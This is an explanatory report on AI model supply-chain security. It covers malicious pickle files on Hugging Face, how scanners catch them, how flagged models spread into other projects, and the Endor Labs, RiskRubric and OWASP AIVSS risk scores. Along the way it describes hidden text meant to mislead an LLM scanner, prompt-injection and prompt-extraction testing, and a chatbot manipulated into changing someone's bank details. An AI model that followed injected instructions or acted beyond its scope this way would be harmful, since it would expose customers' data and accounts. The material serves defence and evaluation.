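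DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model reads the record. With the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it raised 20 false alarms over the three runs, and in seven of them the language model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mainly demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker might also hide text in a file to make the language model judge the code harmless. DITTO caught the one example the researchers describe, but they call their tests preliminary and accept that a more sophisticated attempt might work.

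Even DITTO's 0.7% false alarm rate is high for a site where malicious files are rare. Almost 9% of the files in the test were malicious. If the real site had one malicious file in 10,000 (a made-up figure, and possibly too high), DITTO would catch that file and wrongly flag about 70 others, while PickleScan would wrongly flag nearly 2,900. An "unsafe" label from either scanner is a reason for someone to look at the file, and that person might have time to check everything DITTO flags.

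DITTO is more accurate but slower. It would take almost 12 hours to scan 10,000 files one after another, compared with about 35 minutes for PickleScan. An insurer could still use DITTO to check a handful of models. A hub with millions of repositories might sensibly run a fast scanner on everything and a slower one on whatever it flags, though this would not catch attacks that the fast scanner missed.

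### Where flagged models end up

A flagged model does no harm if nobody uses it, so Nguyen, Le and Babar traced 16,977 models that Insights DB listed as having a security problem in January 2026. They searched public code on GitHub for the models' exact names and noted which of the matching projects also publish software packages. On Hugging Face, they looked for models that other people had fine-tuned from the flagged ones, and for Spaces (small web applications) that mention the flagged ones.

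| Route | Flagged models on it | Where they turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Public code | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 code repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuning | 136 (0.8%) | 419 descendants |
| Hosted applications | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

More than three-quarters of the flagged models appear nowhere in the public code the researchers could search. The other routes involve far fewer models, but they can expose people to problems in models they never chose. The packages are mostly container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. A company that installs one may not know which models the code inside uses.

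Fine-tuning can also hide a model's origin, because the new model has a new name and a new owner. People had downloaded the 419 descendants 22,963 times. Only 43 of the descendants had flags of their own, but the lack of a flag doesn't show that a model is safe if nobody has scanned it. Models can also inherit problems from their parents, and 57 of the flagged models had a flagged parent.

The largest family in the fine-tuning count, with 100 of the 419 descendants, comes from YOLO11. Qin and colleagues also examined YOLO11 and judged it harmless, and its flag a typical false alarm over getattr. Almost a quarter of the "descendants of flagged models" may therefore descend from a model whose loading code is harmless.

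### How developers load them

A name alone is little evidence of how a program uses it, so Nguyen and colleagues more closely examined 1,156 Python files from 817 of the repositories, excluding test files. They replaced every flagged name with the same marker and converted each file into a graph of how data moves through the program. Software found 809 recurring structures in the graphs. The researchers dropped those contained in larger ones and sorted the remaining 195 into four patterns.

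In direct usage, the developer writes the model's name inside the command that downloads or loads it. This is the easiest pattern to spot because the name and the risky command are on the same line. It was also among the most common, with up to 121 occurrences in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for running models.

In local propagation, the developer stores the model's name in a variable and passes that variable to the loading command. One project stores the name of a base model in BASE and the name of an adapter in ADAPTER, then loads both a few lines later. Someone who reads only the loading command has to look further up to learn which models the variables stand for.

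In method propagation, the model's name passes through a function the developer wrote. A program might call its own "detector" function, which downloads the flagged model and returns a working detector, so the rest of the code never mentions the model. The researchers found few examples, at most eight in the two libraries where the pattern appeared.

In the last pattern, condition-guarded propagation, the program loads the model only if some condition holds. The conditions were all practical, such as whether the program already had a saved copy or which of several models the user had chosen, and none was a security check.

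None of the four patterns included a check on the model's provenance (where it came from and whether anyone had altered it), such as comparing the file with a known hash before opening it. Some developers also switched off a protection that their software offered. In one project, the code downloads a flagged model and opens it with PyTorch's restricted loading explicitly disabled.

This finding is a little weaker than it sounds, because the method looks for structures that many programs share and could easily miss a check that only a few developers had written. A company might also vet a model before it reaches the code, by copying approved files to an internal server. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that validation may not be entirely absent. They show only that checking isn't part of the usual way of loading a model, which is unsurprising because the libraries don't require it.

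They also tested whether the code loaded the models in a way that could set off the flagged problem. A pickle file with dangerous instructions, for instance, matters only if the program opens it with a loader that carries them out. For the most common libraries, they identified 554 relevant places in the code, and the loading method could set off the flagged problem in 553. In 272 of these, the developer used a function with no safeguard against dangerous pickle files, and in another 261, the developer left out or disabled an available safeguard. The remaining 20 involved code that runs while the model is in use.

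The near-perfect match deserves some suspicion. The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy noted that its rules for spotting a vulnerable use resemble those already used to flag the models, and that it has no evidence that anyone could exploit these uses. Leaving out a safeguard is also not always dangerous. PyTorch has used its restricted loader by default since version 2.6, so a line of code that is risky with an older version can be much safer with a newer one.

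### One model on all four routes

The study's main example is lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student, a model that most people would have no reason to distrust. The researchers call it distilbert-student. It sorts text by sentiment, so a company could use it to find angry messages from customers. According to the model's Hugging Face page, *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student*, its maker trained it in about 33 minutes to imitate another model, its "teacher". People have downloaded it more than 655,000 times.

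Insights DB flagged the model under a code that Palo Alto Networks' sample report defines as "Arbitrary Code Execution Detected at Model Load Time". Nguyen and colleagues found the model's name in 594 places across 449 code repositories, more than for any other flagged model that isn't just for testing. The repositories include established projects such as Spark NLP, a library for processing text, and Activepieces, a tool for automating office work.

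Activepieces is also an example of the second route, because the project publishes its code as container images. Nguyen and colleagues count five repositories that ship production images with distilbert-student in this way. But running an image that mentions the model may not open the flagged file. The Activepieces file that names the model is written in TypeScript, which isn't normally used to open Python's pickle files, so the program may instead send text to a copy of the model on someone else's server.

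Other people have fine-tuned distilbert-student into 24 new models, which together have 11,925 downloads, more than half of all downloads of flagged models' descendants in the study. Only four of the 24 have switched to safetensors, a format that carries no code. The others kept the older format, and most of them had no scan results, although several triggered warnings about their pickle imports.

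The fourth route leads to 82 Spaces. At least some of them load the model directly, so a Hugging Face server opens the file and then responds to public users. If the file contained harmful instructions, they would be most likely to run there. The researchers call this a plausible risk but don't report that it has happened.

In this example, a developer who visits the model's page can see the flag, but someone who installs a container image, downloads one of the 24 descendants or types a complaint into a Space probably can't. The people responsible for the four routes have no shared record showing that they depend on the same file.

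### How much danger the numbers represent

For the 5,040 projects in the study, a flag is evidence of risk but not proof of malware. Nguyen and colleagues say they treat flags this way, though in another passage they describe flagged models as confirmed malicious, which the evidence doesn't support. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* explains that Guardian treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. By April 2025 this approach had produced 352,000 findings in 51,700 models. When Düzgün searched the whole site for malicious models 19 months later, he found five. He was looking for a narrower kind of attack, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but most of the flags are surely not attacks.

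Some mentions are also harmless by design. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. Counting only Python files that aren't tests reduces the number of repositories from 5,040 to 817, or 16% of the total. The rest mention a flagged model only in tests, in other languages or in other kinds of file. The figure of 817 is a better starting point than 5,040 for roughly estimating how many public projects might actually load a flagged model.

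Even in those projects, a mention in the code doesn't prove that the program loads the model, because the line may belong to a feature that nobody uses. The researchers read the code without running it, which avoided executing thousands of untrusted programs. The counts also don't distinguish developers who chose a model despite its flag from those who chose it before the flag existed, so it's hard to say whether developers ignore warnings or never see them.

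Other gaps make the numbers too low. The study covers only public code, and a company like the insurer would keep its chatbot's code private. It also misses programs that assemble a model's name from pieces, models from other sites, and anything the scanner failed to catch. The study doesn't show whether private companies check their models more carefully than hobbyists do.

Scanners produce many warnings of mixed quality, and those warnings stay on the hub when models are downloaded. Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding a warning or an approval step to the functions that download models. Different libraries often rely on the same few download functions, so changing those would affect many programs. Some companies already sell a version of this. JFrog, for example, offers a service that filters a company's downloads from the hub and blocks models JFrog considers high-risk.

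However, false alarms do more harm when they trigger an automatic block, which stops somebody's work, than when they add a label that briefly worries a visitor. Engineers who lose a day because a harmless YOLO model was blocked will look for a way around the system. The insurer could avoid most of these problems by keeping the register of approved versions that the eight-country guidance calls for. An engineer would record the hash of each version, after checking it with a scanner that analyses context if the model is available only as a pickle file. The insurer's software would then load only files whose hashes match. Because the insurer would be checking a handful of models instead of three million, somebody could investigate every alarm.

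## How Endor Labs and RiskRubric score models

The insurer has to choose a model before adding it to its register. A clean file scan doesn't help much with that choice, because it doesn't cover how the model behaves, how well its makers have documented it or what its licence allows. Some organisations publish scores to help people choose. Endor Labs, which sells software supply chain security, scores models mainly from their public record, such as download counts, documentation and file names. RiskRubric is a free rating service from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. It scores models largely by sending each one more than a thousand test prompts and judging the answers.

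Endor Labs' method can cover far more models than RiskRubric's. Endor Labs launched its scores in October 2024 for the more than 900,000 models then on Hugging Face, according to VentureBeat's *What open source AI models should your enterprise use*. A year later, RiskRubric covered a little over 150. At 1,200 prompts each, testing 900,000 models once would take more than a billion prompts. George Apostolopoulos, a founding engineer at Endor Labs, told VentureBeat that even basic testing is not something that "can be done lightly or easily".

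### What Endor Labs counts

Endor Labs scored open-source packages before it scored models, and it treats a model as another dependency, something a program needs that somebody else made. *Start Clean With AI* (Apostolopoulos and Harnik, 2024) introduced the model scores with 50 checks, each counting for or against a model. The company's current documentation groups its criteria into four categories.

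| Category | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Many downloads and likes; use in many Hugging Face Spaces; a linked paper or GitHub repository | Very few downloads, likes or Spaces |
| Activity | Discussion posts; pull requests (proposed changes) | None listed |
| Operational integrity | A well-known provider; a permissive licence; details of the base model, data, training and evaluation results | Recent creation; restricted access; a missing or restrictive licence; no information about datasets |
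| Security | Weights in safetensors | Pickle, Keras model, executable or Python files; custom code that runs at loading; an author name similar to a popular provider's; example code in the README file |

The overall score is a weighted sum of the four:

total = w₁ × popularity + w₂ × activity + w₃ × operational integrity + w₄ × security

Endor Labs doesn't give the weights, saying only that it adjusts them for "real-world relevance and risk impact", so an outsider can't work out how many likes offset a pickle file. Much of the total also has little to do with security. A restrictive licence, for example, matters legally but has no bearing on whether a model contains a backdoor.

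The security category relies heavily on file names, because Endor Labs identifies a file's format from its name and does not inspect the contents. Files with names ending in .pth, .pt or .ckpt count as pickle, as do those with certain names ending in .bin. Other .bin files don't lower the model's score, so a pickle file with an unlisted .bin name would avoid the deduction. A pickle file that holds only weights lowers the score as much as one that steals passwords.

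Some of Endor Labs' finer rules are sensible. Model files from Keras, another machine-learning library, can carry code in parts called Lambda layers. Endor Labs exempts Keras's weights-only files because they can't carry code. To detect custom loading code, it looks for an entry in the model's configuration or a tag on the model's page. This can catch a model whose code is in a different repository, which a list of file names would miss.

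A model gets only one deduction for pickle, Keras and executable files, and pickle takes precedence. Adding an executable to a repository that already has a pickle file therefore doesn't lower the score further under that rule. Example code in the README lowers the security score because the code could be malicious, although most developers would consider a working example good documentation.

In SecurityWeek's *New Scoring System Helps Secure the Open Source AI Model Supply Chain*, Apostolopoulos said Endor Labs' scans looked for problems "including within the weights" and for malicious example code. The launch post also mentioned warnings from Hugging Face. The current scoring criteria include the presence of example code and risky file types, but no scan results. The company may still run the deeper scans, but a buyer should ask whether they affect the score.

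### What popularity says about safety

Apostolopoulos told SecurityWeek that the main danger is models built to do harm, and that models with a low reputation are the most likely to be malicious. Evidence from Hugging Face partly supports this. A company that refused any model with fewer than 10,000 downloads would have avoided all five malicious models Düzgün found, but it would also have refused a vast number of harmless ones.

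But the same rule would have let through the fake OpenAI release that reached the trending list, and scripts can inflate download counts. Endor Labs' deduction for lookalike author names might not have helped either, because the account name, Open-OSS, is not a close misspelling of OpenAI. A popular model can also have an unresolved warning, as with distilbert-student, the flagged sentiment model.

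How much weight popularity deserves also depends on who is asking. Suppose that one obscure model in 10,000 is malicious, against one popular model in a million, and that a popular model has 1,000 times as many users. (All three figures are made up.) An insurer choosing a single model is then 100 times safer with a popular one. For Hugging Face, which has to decide what to inspect, the popular model is the bigger worry, because the expected number of victims is ten times as high:

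(1,000 × 1/1,000,000) ÷ (1 × 1/10,000) = 10

Download counts are at best evidence about whether a model has been tampered with. A model can have hundreds of thousands of downloads even if any customer could get it to break its rules with a prompt, because most people who download it will never have tried.

Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues analysed 7,902 Hugging Face projects and found that those that reported evaluations were much more likely to document risks such as biases and limitations. This supports Endor Labs' credit for evaluation results. But they also found that 789 high performers from the site's largest competitive leaderboard were less accountable in documenting risks. A place on a leaderboard isn't the same as popularity, and documenting a risk doesn't remove it, but the result is a reason to doubt that prominent developers are more careful.

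The popularity and activity categories also favour established models. If a developer fixes a flaw and publishes the corrected model in a new repository, that repository starts with no downloads, no likes and a deduction for being new, while the flawed original keeps its points. Under the published criteria, discussion posts raise the score regardless of their content, so a thread warning of malware would seem to count as much as a thread of thanks. Low activity may also just mean that a model is finished, since Apostolopoulos himself described models to VentureBeat as "fairly static" compared with software packages.

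He told SecurityWeek that users may trust a model but "must verify" it. The score doesn't verify it, because counting downloads doesn't require running the model.

### How RiskRubric tests a model

RiskRubric runs the models it scores. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) introduced it in August 2025 with one-page report cards for more than 40 models. It opened fully on 18 September with more than 150 models, according to *RiskRubric.ai Now Generally Available as the First-Ever AI Model Risk Leaderboard* (Cloud Security Alliance and Noma Security, 2025). These models included closed ones such as GPT-4 and Claude, which Endor Labs' Hugging Face scores didn't cover. Noma Security built the testing engine, Haize Labs contributed automated attacks, and Harmonic Security worked on privacy.

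RiskRubric rates each model on six "pillars". *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) gives their weights and those for a second version, which Catteddu announced in June 2026.

| Pillar | What RiskRubric looks at | Version 1 weight | Version 2 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Published data sources, training details and licence terms | 15% | 16% |
| Reliability | How much the answers vary when it repeats a test | 20% | 16% |
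| Security | Resistance to jailbreaks, injected instructions and hostile code | 25% | 20% |
| Privacy | Requests for personal data; leaks of training data | 20% | 16% |
| Safety | Harmful content and false statements | 15% | 16% |
| Reputation | The model's history and improvement over time | 5% | Dropped |
| Excessive agency | Whether the system stays within its permitted scope | None | 16% |

Each pillar has several indicators, and Reavis (2025), in *RiskRubric*, explains three of them. RiskRubric measures prompt injection by sending inputs written to override the model's safeguards or extract hidden information, and it keeps transcripts of the attempts that work. In the insurer's case, a successful attempt could be a customer's message that gets the chatbot to print its system prompt. RiskRubric measures misinformation by comparing the model's answers with trusted references. It measures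 leaks of personal information by trying to draw out private details and labeling whatever appears by severity.

Gal Moyal of Noma told ReversingLabs that the engine covers 125 risky behaviours and that automated judges assess the answers. A formula turns the indicators into a score from 0 to 100 for each pillar, then combines the weighted pillar scores into a total and a grade from A to F. The transcripts may be more useful to the insurer than the grade, because its engineers can read what got through and write a filter for it.

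RiskRubric bases its transparency score on documents and its reputation score on a model's history, rather than on testing. Together these scores made up 20% of the version 1 total, so a well-documented model from an established developer also had an advantage here, though a much smaller one than popularity and paperwork can bring under Endor Labs' criteria.

Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025) reported fairly reassuring first results in September 2025. Total scores ranged from 47 to 94, with a median of 81, and 54% of models earned an A or B. A second cluster scored between 50 and 67, in the C and D range, and relatively few models fell between the two groups. Hugging Face described the lower group as offering only medium to low protection and advised readers not to assume that the average model is safe. The results cover popular models that companies were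 likely to deploy, so they are weak evidence about the hundreds of thousands of other models on Hugging Face.

Scores varied most on safety, and models with good security almost always did well on safety. Hugging Face concluded that safety seems to be a by-product of strong security. That may be partly true, but the tests overlap. RiskRubric's security tests include jailbreaks, and its safety tests use adversarial prompts that try to draw out harmful content. A model that refuses such prompts would do well on both pillars even if it had no other strengths. Hugging Face doesn't report how strongly the two scores correlate.

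### What version 2 would change

Catteddu says the reputation pillar was dropped because version 1 combined a supplier's track record with the behaviour of its model. A respected company can release a model that is easier to manipulate than one from an unknown company. Endor Labs still gives models credit for coming from a reputable provider.

The replacement, excessive agency, covers actions a system takes beyond its instructions. The insurer's chatbot is allowed to look up a policy and open a claim. If a persistent customer got it to change the bank details on somebody else's policy, it would exceed its scope, even if everything it wrote was polite and accurate. A text-only test of the underlying model might never reveal this.

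Version 2 would rate AI agents and MCP servers as well as models, with weights that vary by type of system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data, and an MCP server is the program that offers those tools. PointGuard AI, a security company that helped write the indicators for these servers, lists checks such as whether a tool's description matches what it does and whether its code contains passwords or other secrets.

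The published weights are 20% for security and 16% for each of the other five pillars, so the total is close to a plain average, which would give each pillar 16.7%.

The other large change is who does the testing. Noma's engine produced all the version 1 scores, which Catteddu calls a single viewpoint and a single point of failure. In version 2, several organisations would run their own scanners under the Alliance's rules, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk, an AI security company. They would have to keep the raw results for audit, state which version of the method they used and disclose when they scored their own products. Their scores would also have to stay stable "within reasonable bounds" when they retested the same system.

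Each score would come with a confidence index based on the number of scanners that contributed to it. As Catteddu describes it, the index would not reflect how much the scanners' scores differ. Three scanners that gave a model 74, 75 and 76 would produce the same index as three that gave it 50, 75 and 100, although the second set is much less informative. Publishing the range of scores beside the average would help. Scanners that send similar prompts would also tend to miss the same flaws, so three results could be little more informative than one.

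Version 2 doesn't seem to have launched. The Cloud Security Alliance promised it for the third quarter of 2026 in *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026). In late November, Catteddu's announcement still described the launch as upcoming, and the Alliance doesn't appear to have announced it since. But parts of version 2 are in use. Tarre (2026) reported in June, in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring*, that Tumeryk had released a trial version of its own scoring service based on the new framework.

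### How a good average hides a weak area

Suppose the insurer is considering a model that scores 40 on security and 90 on every other pillar. Its totals would be:

version 1: 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 90 = 77.5

version 2: 0.20 × 40 + 0.80 × 90 = 80

Hugging Face suggests setting a minimum total score, such as 75, for buying or deploying a model. This model passes under both sets of weights, and scores higher under the set that gives security less weight. The article's author added in a comment that several companies already fast-track models above a chosen threshold automatically and give the others extra review. At those companies, fast-tracking this model would be a mistake if it were going into a public chatbot, where any visitor can attack it.

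A model that scores 90 on every other pillar needs only 30 on security to reach 75 under the old weights, and 15 under version 2's weights. If it scored 94 on every other pillar, it would pass under version 2's weights with a security score of zero.

Models with such uneven scores may be rare, because security and safety scores tend to rise and fall together. If the example model also scored 40 on safety, its total would fall to 70 under the old weights and 72 under the new ones, so it would fail. A weak score on excessive agency, which seems likely in a model that is easy to manipulate, would bring the version 2 total to 64. The average therefore catches a weakness that affects several pillars but can miss one confined to a single pillar.

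The Cloud Security Alliance has said nothing publicly about its scoring that would rule out the example. The summary of its *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) explains that scores reflect an attack's impact, its likelihood and how often it succeeds. The summary also mentions "dynamic risk weighting" and "standardized scoring thresholds", either of which might limit the total of a model with one very weak pillar, but it doesn't describe a minimum score for any pillar. A company that plans to approve models by their totals should find out whether a very weak pillar limits the total before it sets its threshold.

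A different formula would help only a little. A weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so low scores pull the result down more. It would give the example model 73.5 under the old weights, just below the threshold, but 76.5 under the new ones.

A separate minimum for each important pillar is simpler and more dependable. John Carberry of the security company Xcape gave ReversingLabs the example of a firm that refuses any model graded below B on security or privacy. RAND reasons similarly about stolen weights, where one open route can determine the security level. RiskRubric publishes the pillar scores, so the insurer can apply such a rule whatever the formula for the total. It could also adjust the minimums for each use. A mediocre privacy score might be acceptable for an internal tool that summarises public news, but it would not be for a chatbot connected to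 policy records.

Endor Labs' total has the same weakness, and the missing weights make it harder to judge. If the four categories counted equally, which is only a guess, a model with 95 for popularity, 90 for activity, 90 for operational integrity and 25 for security would total 75. Endor Labs also scores each category separately, and the security score is the one for the insurer to read first.

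Another security company, Qualys, has run into the same problem with averages. It scores the risk to groups of computers, and used to take the plain average across each group. Its *Platform Level TruRisk™ v2 Formula for Tags and Business Entities* warns that a group with ten critical machines and 100 low-risk ones could still get a medium or low risk score, and that adding a high-risk machine could even lower the score. Qualys calls these effects "Risk Dilution" and a "False Sense of Security". RiskRubric averages qualities of one model rather than machines in a group, but a plain average can hide the worst scores in both cases. Qualys now has a formula that gives the worst machines more weight, but customers stay on the old average until they ask to switch, according to its *TruRisk™ Score for Tags and Business Entities*.

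### Whether the scores agree, last or predict anything

A score is useful if other careful scorers reach similar results, if it doesn't change without cause, and if models with bad scores cause more trouble. Neither Endor Labs nor the Alliance appears to have published evidence on any of these points.

It would be easy to test whether Endor Labs and RiskRubric agree, because both have scored many of the same well-known open-weight models. Their scores probably differ, since a popular, well-documented model in safetensors format could score very well with Endor Labs even if most of RiskRubric's jailbreaks work on it. If so, the two scores would measure different things, and the insurer would learn more from reading both than from averaging them.

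Chance alone limits how precisely 200 attack prompts can measure a model's security. If 20 of them succeed, or 10%, the model's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 15%. If the security score were the percentage of attacks that fail, two models scoring 88 and 91 might be equally secure. The total score varies less, because a four-point change in security moves it by only one point under the old weights. The averaging that hides weak areas therefore also makes the total look steadier than the scores behind it. Moyal spoke of thousands of adversarial prompts per model, which would narrow the range, but errors by the automated judges would widen it.

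Scores can also go out of date. Carberry pointed out that a score is valid only at the moment of the test, since developers keep changing their models. Moyal replied that RiskRubric tests new versions as they come out and everything else once a month. Sima also described monthly updates, but the Cloud Security Alliance promised daily scoring in its *RiskRubric Overview* (2025). The difference matters for a hosted model because its supplier can change it overnight.

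Endor Labs revises its scoring criteria, so a model's score can change even when the model doesn't. According to an older edition of its documentation, *AI model scores*, restricted access might raise a model's security score and being outdated might lower it. Under the current criteria, restricted access only lowers the score, and the age penalty applies to new models. A company tracking a model's score over the years would need to know which criteria produced each figure.

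The model that RiskRubric grades also differs from the system that the insurer runs, because the insurer has fine-tuned its copy, written a system prompt and connected it to policy records. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* argues that inspecting a model's weights reveals very little about how an agent built on it will behave, and that testers have to simulate the agent at work in various settings. Snyk, also a security vendor, measures how often attacks succeed and how much computing they take. By that standard, a high security score means that most of the attacks testers tried either failed or took a lot of computing, though a successful attack that takes little computing may still exist.

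Carberry warned that developers might also train a model to do well on a public leaderboard without making it safer. Moyal answered that the engine varies its attacks too much for this to be easy. That seems a fair defence for the tested pillars, but it doesn't apply to likes and downloads, which take no skill to inflate.

Most of the organisations behind the scores sell related products or services. Endor Labs' scores are part of its product. Noma sells AI posture management and runtime protection, and Harmonic Security's *Introducing RiskRubric* (2025) describes the company as protecting sensitive data that goes into AI tools. Rohit Valia, Tumeryk's chief executive, co-authored the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (2026), and his company sells assessments based on it. PointGuard AI plans to supply scores using indicators it helped to define.

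This is common in security, where the people who know how to test a product often work for companies that sell protection. It doesn't show that any score is wrong, but a company that sells AI security benefits when customers see many risks, and the version 2 disclosure rule covers only scores for a scanner operator's own or affiliated products. Keeping raw results for audit is a better safeguard, if someone outside the group can audit them.

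Arnault Chazareix, an engineering manager at the security company GitGuardian, told ReversingLabs that RiskRubric is "probably" better than what most people currently do, "which is nothing". Its scores seem adequate for narrowing a list of ten models to three, but they are a weak basis for approving a model automatically.

Evidence on whether the scores predict harm would be the most valuable and the hardest to get. With about 150 models and few public incidents traceable to a particular one, the Alliance might wait years to learn whether D-grade models cause more harm than A-grade ones. It would also have to account for how widely companies use each model, since a popular one has more chances to go wrong. Endor Labs is better placed because its scores cover much of Hugging Face, where people keep finding malicious models. If it has kept its old scores, it could publish the score each malicious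 model had the day before anyone reported it, alongside the scores of harmless models of similar age and size.

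## How OWASP's AIVSS scores a flaw in an AI agent

A grade for a whole model can help the insurer choose one, but the engineers can't use it to judge how urgent a particular flaw in the finished chatbot is. For ordinary software, they would look up the flaw's CVSS score. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, is developing an addition to CVSS for AI agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). AIVSS raises a flaw's CVSS score according to what the agent can do.

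AIVSS is still a draft. OWASP released version 0.5 in 2025 and planned to publish it as version 1.0 "in the near future". Version 0.8 followed on 19 March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026), and no later version had appeared by early December.

### How CVSS 4.0 produces a number

One of OWASP's worked examples is an attack on the AI supply chain, like the one on the LiteLLM package in March 2026. A hacker working for a government uses a false identity to contribute code to an open-source library for building agents. When an agent that uses the library starts up, the code takes over the machine.

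An assessor makes eleven choices to score this flaw in CVSS 4.0. Five describe how easy the attack is: where the attacker can launch it from, how complex it is, whether it depends on special conditions, what access the attacker needs beforehand and whether a user has to do anything. All five answers are the worst ones for the defender. Three more rate the damage to the vulnerable system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and all three are High. The last three rate the same kinds of damage to other systems, and OWASP enters "none" for each.

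A calculator then matches the choices to one of 270 scores in a lookup table and adjusts that score for where the flaw falls between neighbouring entries, as *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) explains. The library flaw gets 9.3 out of 10. AIVSS uses the same bands as CVSS, in which scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High and 9.0 or more Critical.

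### What AIVSS adds

OWASP argues that the same flaw is worse in an agent than in passive software. For example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 might let an outsider send commands to a database. That is dangerous in a reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw might also read the data, work out what it means and email it to a competitor. OWASP calls such abilities a "force multiplier" and has the assessor rate ten of them at 0, 0.5 or 1 each.

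| Factor | Scores 0 if the agent | Scores 1 if the agent | Library example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Needs a person's approval for every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | Has none, or can only read | Has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud servers | 1 |
| Language | Takes only structured inputs | Plans and uses tools on plain-language instructions | 0 |
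| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Bases decisions on broad signals from its environment | 0 |
| Non-determinism | Behaves the same way every time | Varies widely, with weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Leaves a full record of its decisions | Leaves no way to trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Has no memory | Remembers across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | Uses one fixed account | Takes on other roles as it runs | 1 |
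| Multi-agent | Works alone | Belongs to a complex group of agents | 1 |
| Self-modification | Has a fixed set-up | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0 |

A score of 0.5 is for cases in between, such as memory that lasts for one session. The assessor adds up the ten scores and puts the sum into two formulas:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

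AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP uses 0.97 as the default, reasoning that many attacks on agents are just text that anyone can copy, and that attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack.

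The mitigation factor defaults to 1.00, which is also the value for absent or weak protection. It is 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection, which must be tested and reliably enforced.

The library example has a factor sum of 6.5 and uses both defaults:

uplift = (10 − 9.3) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 0.44

AIVSS = (9.3 + 0.44) × 1.00 = 9.74, which rounds to 9.7

The flaw was Critical before the calculation and is still Critical after it.

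### How much the ten factors matter

In the library example, the score would be 9.3 if all ten factors were 0 and 10.0 if they were all 1. The score can therefore differ by at most 0.7 between a closely supervised assistant and an agent that runs a company's cloud servers without supervision.

AIVSS adds much more to the scores of mild flaws. In another of the examples, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. AIVSS raises this flaw's score from 2.1 under CVSS to 7.1. A true force multiplier would do the opposite and add most to the worst flaws. Any scale that stops at 10 has some version of this problem, because a flaw at 9.3 has almost no room to rise.

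Rearranging the formula makes its effect easier to see. If s stands for (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier, the score before mitigation is:

(1 − s) × CVSS + s × 10

This is a weighted average of the flaw's CVSS score and 10. For an agent with a factor sum of 7.5 and the default multiplier, s is about 0.73, so any difference between two CVSS scores shrinks to about 27% of its size. Every flaw with a CVSS score of 6.2 or more becomes Critical. Even a CVSS score of 0 (no severity) would become 7.3, which is High.

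Where the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example by limiting its tools or memory, and warns that patching the flaw alone "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". This is true of the score, since a patch that reduced the assistant's CVSS score from 2.1 to 0 would still leave an AIVSS score of 6.3. But a patch that worked would stop the attack, whatever the score. Restricting the agent may still be wise, since it also limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

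Some factors also add points for things already included in the CVSS score. OWASP tells assessors to rate damage to other systems by everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools and links to other agents, and then to add points for the same tools and links. The library example avoids this double counting only by ignoring the instruction. It rates damage to other systems as "none", yet gives the agent the highest score on the multi-agent factor because the bad library might spread. If all three ratings for other systems were High, the CVSS score would be 10.0 and the ten factors could not raise it.

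### Ten examples and their bands

OWASP works through one example for each of the ten risks it considers central to agents. The right-hand column shows what each example would score with strong mitigation.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS | AIVSS with strong mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration of several agents | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
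| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| Access control | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| Impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| Critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 6.1 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 4.7 |

CVSS rates three of the ten as Critical and spreads the others over High, Medium and Low. AIVSS rates seven as Critical and three as High, so an engineer with time to fix only three would choose them more easily using CVSS.

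OWASP says that the uplift can significantly change the order of findings, and it tells users to prioritise by the new ranking. In its own examples, the only change is that cascading failures move above impersonation, by a tenth of a point. If the factors describe the agent, all its flaws share one factor sum, so with equal multipliers and mitigation their AIVSS ranking is the same as their CVSS ranking. The ranking can then change only when an organisation compares different agents or rates the factors separately for each flaw, as the worked examples do.

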